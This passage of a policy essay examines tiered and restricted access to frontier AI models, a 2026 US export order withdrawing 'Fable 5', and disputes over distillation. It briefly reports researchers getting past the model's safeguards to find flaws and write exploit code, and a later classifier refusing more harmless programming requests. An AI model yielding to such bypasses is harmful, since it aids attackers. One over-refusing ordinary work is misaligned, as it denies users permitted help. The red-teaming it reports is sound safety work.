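| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | Around 20 partners | Older models for 13 days, then GPT-5.6 |
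| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in an early-access programme, with the strongest hacking functions only for trusted testers | The model without those functions, some days later |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science organisations | Fable 5.2 |

OpenAI held back part of GPT-6 Astra because it was the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In October, Anthropic replaced its invitation-only project with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

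### Companies that refuse Chinese customers

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their products in China, so Chinese companies have no access rather than access to a weaker version. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company that is majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or another unsupported country, wherever it operates. The Decoder reported that this could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

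Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives security and competition as reasons for restricting sales to Chinese firms. The company said that Chinese law can force firms to share data or help intelligence services, and that these firms could use its models to speed up their own AI development and compete with American and allied firms. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an Anthropic executive put the cost in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" and accepted that some of the business would go to competitors.

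According to the AFP report *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025), the absence of American products spurred the growth of Chinese models such as Alibaba's and Baidu's. This is the protected market that Nvidia's Huang warns about. But China's own internet controls would have kept most of these services out anyway, so American companies' refusal to serve China cannot explain all of that growth.

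### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

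Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but if it was right, the order denied allied companies a capability they could get from China. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the order's short life to this foreign availability.

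The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to set aside computing power for government research.

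Foreign partners in Glasswing fared worse than American ones. Techzine reported that Dragos, an American industrial security company, still had Mythos Preview during the withdrawal. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received an invitation to the project but then learned that it could not have access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could have access.

### A voluntary framework

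Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on the release of frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) tests how good models are at hacking and uses a classified method to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

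In the 1990s, a foreign bank could look up the US export limit on computer speed and see which computers it could buy. The NSA's threshold for AI models is secret, so a foreign bank now cannot tell which models Washington may hold back next. Tech Policy Press warns that a published limit on the computing power used to train a model would also have faults, because developers can cheaply improve a model after training without exceeding the limit.

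The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Only the companies taking part know the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Axios reported that developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the government's review and log everyone who used it. It was unclear whether foreign governments could be among the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

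Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and released it widely only after the administration approved. Conner's think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but the sequence of events supports his argument. Anthropic received the order even though it had let government testers probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

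The framework does not cover open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The closest substitutes for the American models are mostly Chinese and free to download, so they fall outside it.

### Which tiers are for safety and which for leverage?

One useful test of a restriction's purpose is whether a foreign customer gets the same version as an American in the same business. By this test, Fable 5's safeguards are mainly for safety, since German and American accountants get the same classifiers. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra's missing hacking functions.

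The selected-partner programmes are harder to classify. Anthropic chose organisations, including foreign ones, for the importance of their software, which is a safety reason. But it expanded the group in consultation with the US government, and in its April announcement it called for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The ownership rule is openly about both rivalry and security. The classifier that guards against copying is too, since it protects Anthropic's business and makes it harder for others to release a similar model without safeguards.

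The motive behind the June order is the least clear. Banning foreigners did not fit the stated worry, because an American could have bypassed the safeguards just as easily. One possible, mundane explanation is that export law applies to foreigners and was the quickest tool available. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote after the controls ended that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That word could refer to safety or something broader. The Pentagon had also been fighting Anthropic in court since early that year over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

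The American government has bargained with access to chips, as in the trade talks with China and the delayed approvals for the Emirates. Hosted models also give it potential leverage, but by December 2026 no public account described it demanding anything from another country in return for access to one. The concessions made in June came from an American company.

### How a hosted model differs from an engine or a chip

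Buyers can keep using hardware after the supplier cuts them off. Iran flew its F-14s for decades after Washington cut off their parts, and a Chinese data centre keeps its Nvidia chips when shipments stop. Customers of Fable 5, by contrast, lost access to the model within hours. GPS is the closest comparison, but the United States never switched off the civilian signal worldwide.

The June order also showed that the Commerce Department can make AI companies cut off other countries, a power that Farrell and Newman found Washington lacked over internet companies in 2019. Anthropic also began keeping records of all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to detect misuse. Foreign companies that use these models therefore have to consider who could read their work, as well as who could cut off their access.

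The supplier can also alter the product after the customer has started using it. When Fable 5 returned in July, after customers lost access in June, its new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. Anthropic announced the change and tells users when a request goes to the older model. A less transparent supplier could make a similar change without telling anyone, and customers would struggle to prove it. By contrast, the maker of a weakened fighter or chip cannot easily change it after the sale.

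However, switching is often easy. Developers reach most hosted models by sending and receiving text, so a small company can sometimes change supplier by editing a few lines of code and testing the results. Hosted models have no equivalent of the decades of Nvidia software that kept Chinese programmers on its chips. When Fable 5 disappeared, customers could use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or several Chinese models, so they lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. In the leverage model, *L* was small for most of them.

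Large organisations switch suppliers less easily. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and building products on it for banks and hospitals. Switching to another model would mean repeating security checks, training and tests. Such customers are the most likely to stay dependent, but their reliance comes from ordinary business use and has little to do with tiers.

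The price gap pushes customers towards cheaper alternatives. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to DW. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 to 2% was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. Whether he is right depends on how much a customer spends on AI. Suppose a job is worth $100 when the best model does it and $98 when a model at a tenth of the price does it. If the best model costs $10, the company is left with $90 using that model and $97 using the cheaper one. If the best model costs $1, the company is left with $99 using that model and $97.90 using the cheaper one. Graylin's argument is strongest for companies that run huge volumes of routine work.

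### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Rivals could not learn from a jet engine in this way, although Chinese engineers did learn to build fighters through the Su-27 licence.

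In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results, a practice known as distillation. Fudan University (2026), in a memo giving a Chinese academic view, noted that Anthropic used the same announcement to argue for American export controls on chips. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic by distillation but still supported open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

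Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported. Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw irony in the complaints about distillation, because Anthropic had trained its own models on huge amounts of internet text without asking permission, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Michigan Public (2026) reported. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to use its models' answers to build competitors.

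The most detailed independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, published by AsiaOne in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated methods to distil US models, partly to make up for the shortage of chips, which Reuters noted could undercut the chip controls. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

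If the official is right, Chinese developers still depend on American models, because they need a newer one to learn from each time the frontier moves, and blocking them would slow them down. If the other two are right, Chinese models would keep improving even if blocked, only somewhat more slowly. In either case, holding back the newest model is not a complete defence, because developers can distil older models too. A cyber unit of the Chinese military reportedly distilled GPT-3.5, which OpenAI introduced in 2022.

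### What other countries did

Most governments that wanted their own AI had decided to build it long before June 2026. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released its open-weight Falcon models in 2023, and Saudi Arabia set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were also trying to buy large numbers of American chips, so they were replacing the models while importing the hardware.

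Japan's industry ministry began paying for developers' computing power in February 2024. The Indian cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission a month later. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. These programmes had several aims, such as jobs, local languages and keeping data at home, so fear of an American cut-off was at most part of the reason.

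Even a decision made very close to the withdrawal may not be a response to it. Germany's National Security Council decided to found an AI Security Institute on 8 June, four days before the order. LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) traces the decision to a commitment Germany made in Seoul in 2024. Moreover, the institute will study models, not replace American ones.

European companies already had a local supplier. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, *The Next Web* reported. The withdrawal may have brought Mistral customers, but the company was already building large models, and releasing a model does not show how many people use it. The 1999 count of 805 foreign encryption products did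 not measure use either.

Demand for Chinese open models also grew before the withdrawal. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, found in November 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are a rough measure, since one company may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for millions of users. But the figures suggest that price and the freedom to modify the models were already attracting users without an American ban.

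*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. These developers could use every American model on sale, so the availability of foreign models, rather than restrictions on American ones, explains their choice.

Amazon responded by releasing Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese ones. According to *The Rundown AI*, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Once a foreign government has downloaded Ergo, the US government cannot switch it off. Ergo may therefore keep users on American technology, as the improved GPS signal did, but it gives the United States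 very little leverage over them.

The June withdrawal is too recent to have produced a new national model. Its effect is more likely to appear first in purchasing, if governments and large companies start to require a second supplier or a model they can run themselves.

### The argument for tiers and the argument against

The main argument for tiers is that they limit misuse. A developer that could sell only one version of a model would have to either put a powerful hacking tool on general sale or keep the whole model to itself. Safeguards let it sell a restricted version instead, and they work fairly well. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general method of defeating its classifiers and did not find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress. Anthropic accepts that no model can resist every attempt.

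Critics reply that safeguards on American models matter less once a similar model is free to download. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A delay before that happens is still useful if people use it well. For example, the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within about two months.

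The length of the delay is uncertain. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5 and rivalled it on general benchmarks, though that does not mean it was as good at hacking. Anthropic also says that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, which reduces the benefit of the head start.

Giving defenders early access also means choosing which defenders get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies' new power to help decide who can use the best tools. A European hospital depends on much the same software as an American one, so it may benefit when American partners repair that software. But it cannot use the strongest model to check its own systems unless it, or someone working for it, passes the vetting. ENISA's experience suggests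 that an invitation does not guarantee access.

Some also value tiers for the bargaining power they might bring. Washington can now threaten to withdraw a model within hours, whereas an air force cut off from spare parts takes much longer to run out. But most customers can switch to a nearly equal model, so the threat is weak except against organisations that need the very best, mainly in security and research. It would be stronger if American companies had a long lead and acted together, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, which they could do at any time.

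The main objection to tiers is that they damage trust. Buyers learn much more about the risk of losing a product when it is withdrawn without warning than when it is weakened in a known and stable way. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the White House order affected allies and rivals alike. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a shift in which governments treat access to frontier models as a national security matter, while companies and officials settle individual cases as they arise.

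Defenders of the government can answer that the order lasted 18 days, covered two models out of many and cut off American users too. They can also say that a state that never acts on a security warning is not a safe supplier either. Clear rules would be a better reply. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a lawful process with published standards.

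Analysts at the risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned in June that limits on American models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. This worry applies much more to delayed or withdrawn models than to safeguarded ones. A company that waits 13 days for GPT-5.6 will probably not leave OpenAI, but one that loses a model in the middle of a project may keep a Chinese or French model ready afterwards. Once it has tested the alternative, switching is easier the next time. Many customers already choose Chinese models for their price, so some losses blamed on American tiers may have happened anyway.

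Tiers can also encourage countries to build their own models. In the earlier formula for when a state funds a substitute, the withdrawal raised *p*, the expected chance of a cut-off. Open-weight models reduce *L*, because a country that loses American access can use them instead. They also reduce *C*, the cost of a substitute, because a government can adapt a Chinese, French or American open model instead of training its own from scratch. Many countries may therefore use a hosted American model for daily work and keep an open one in reserve, which would make it much harder to threaten them with a cut-off even though they would still be American customers.
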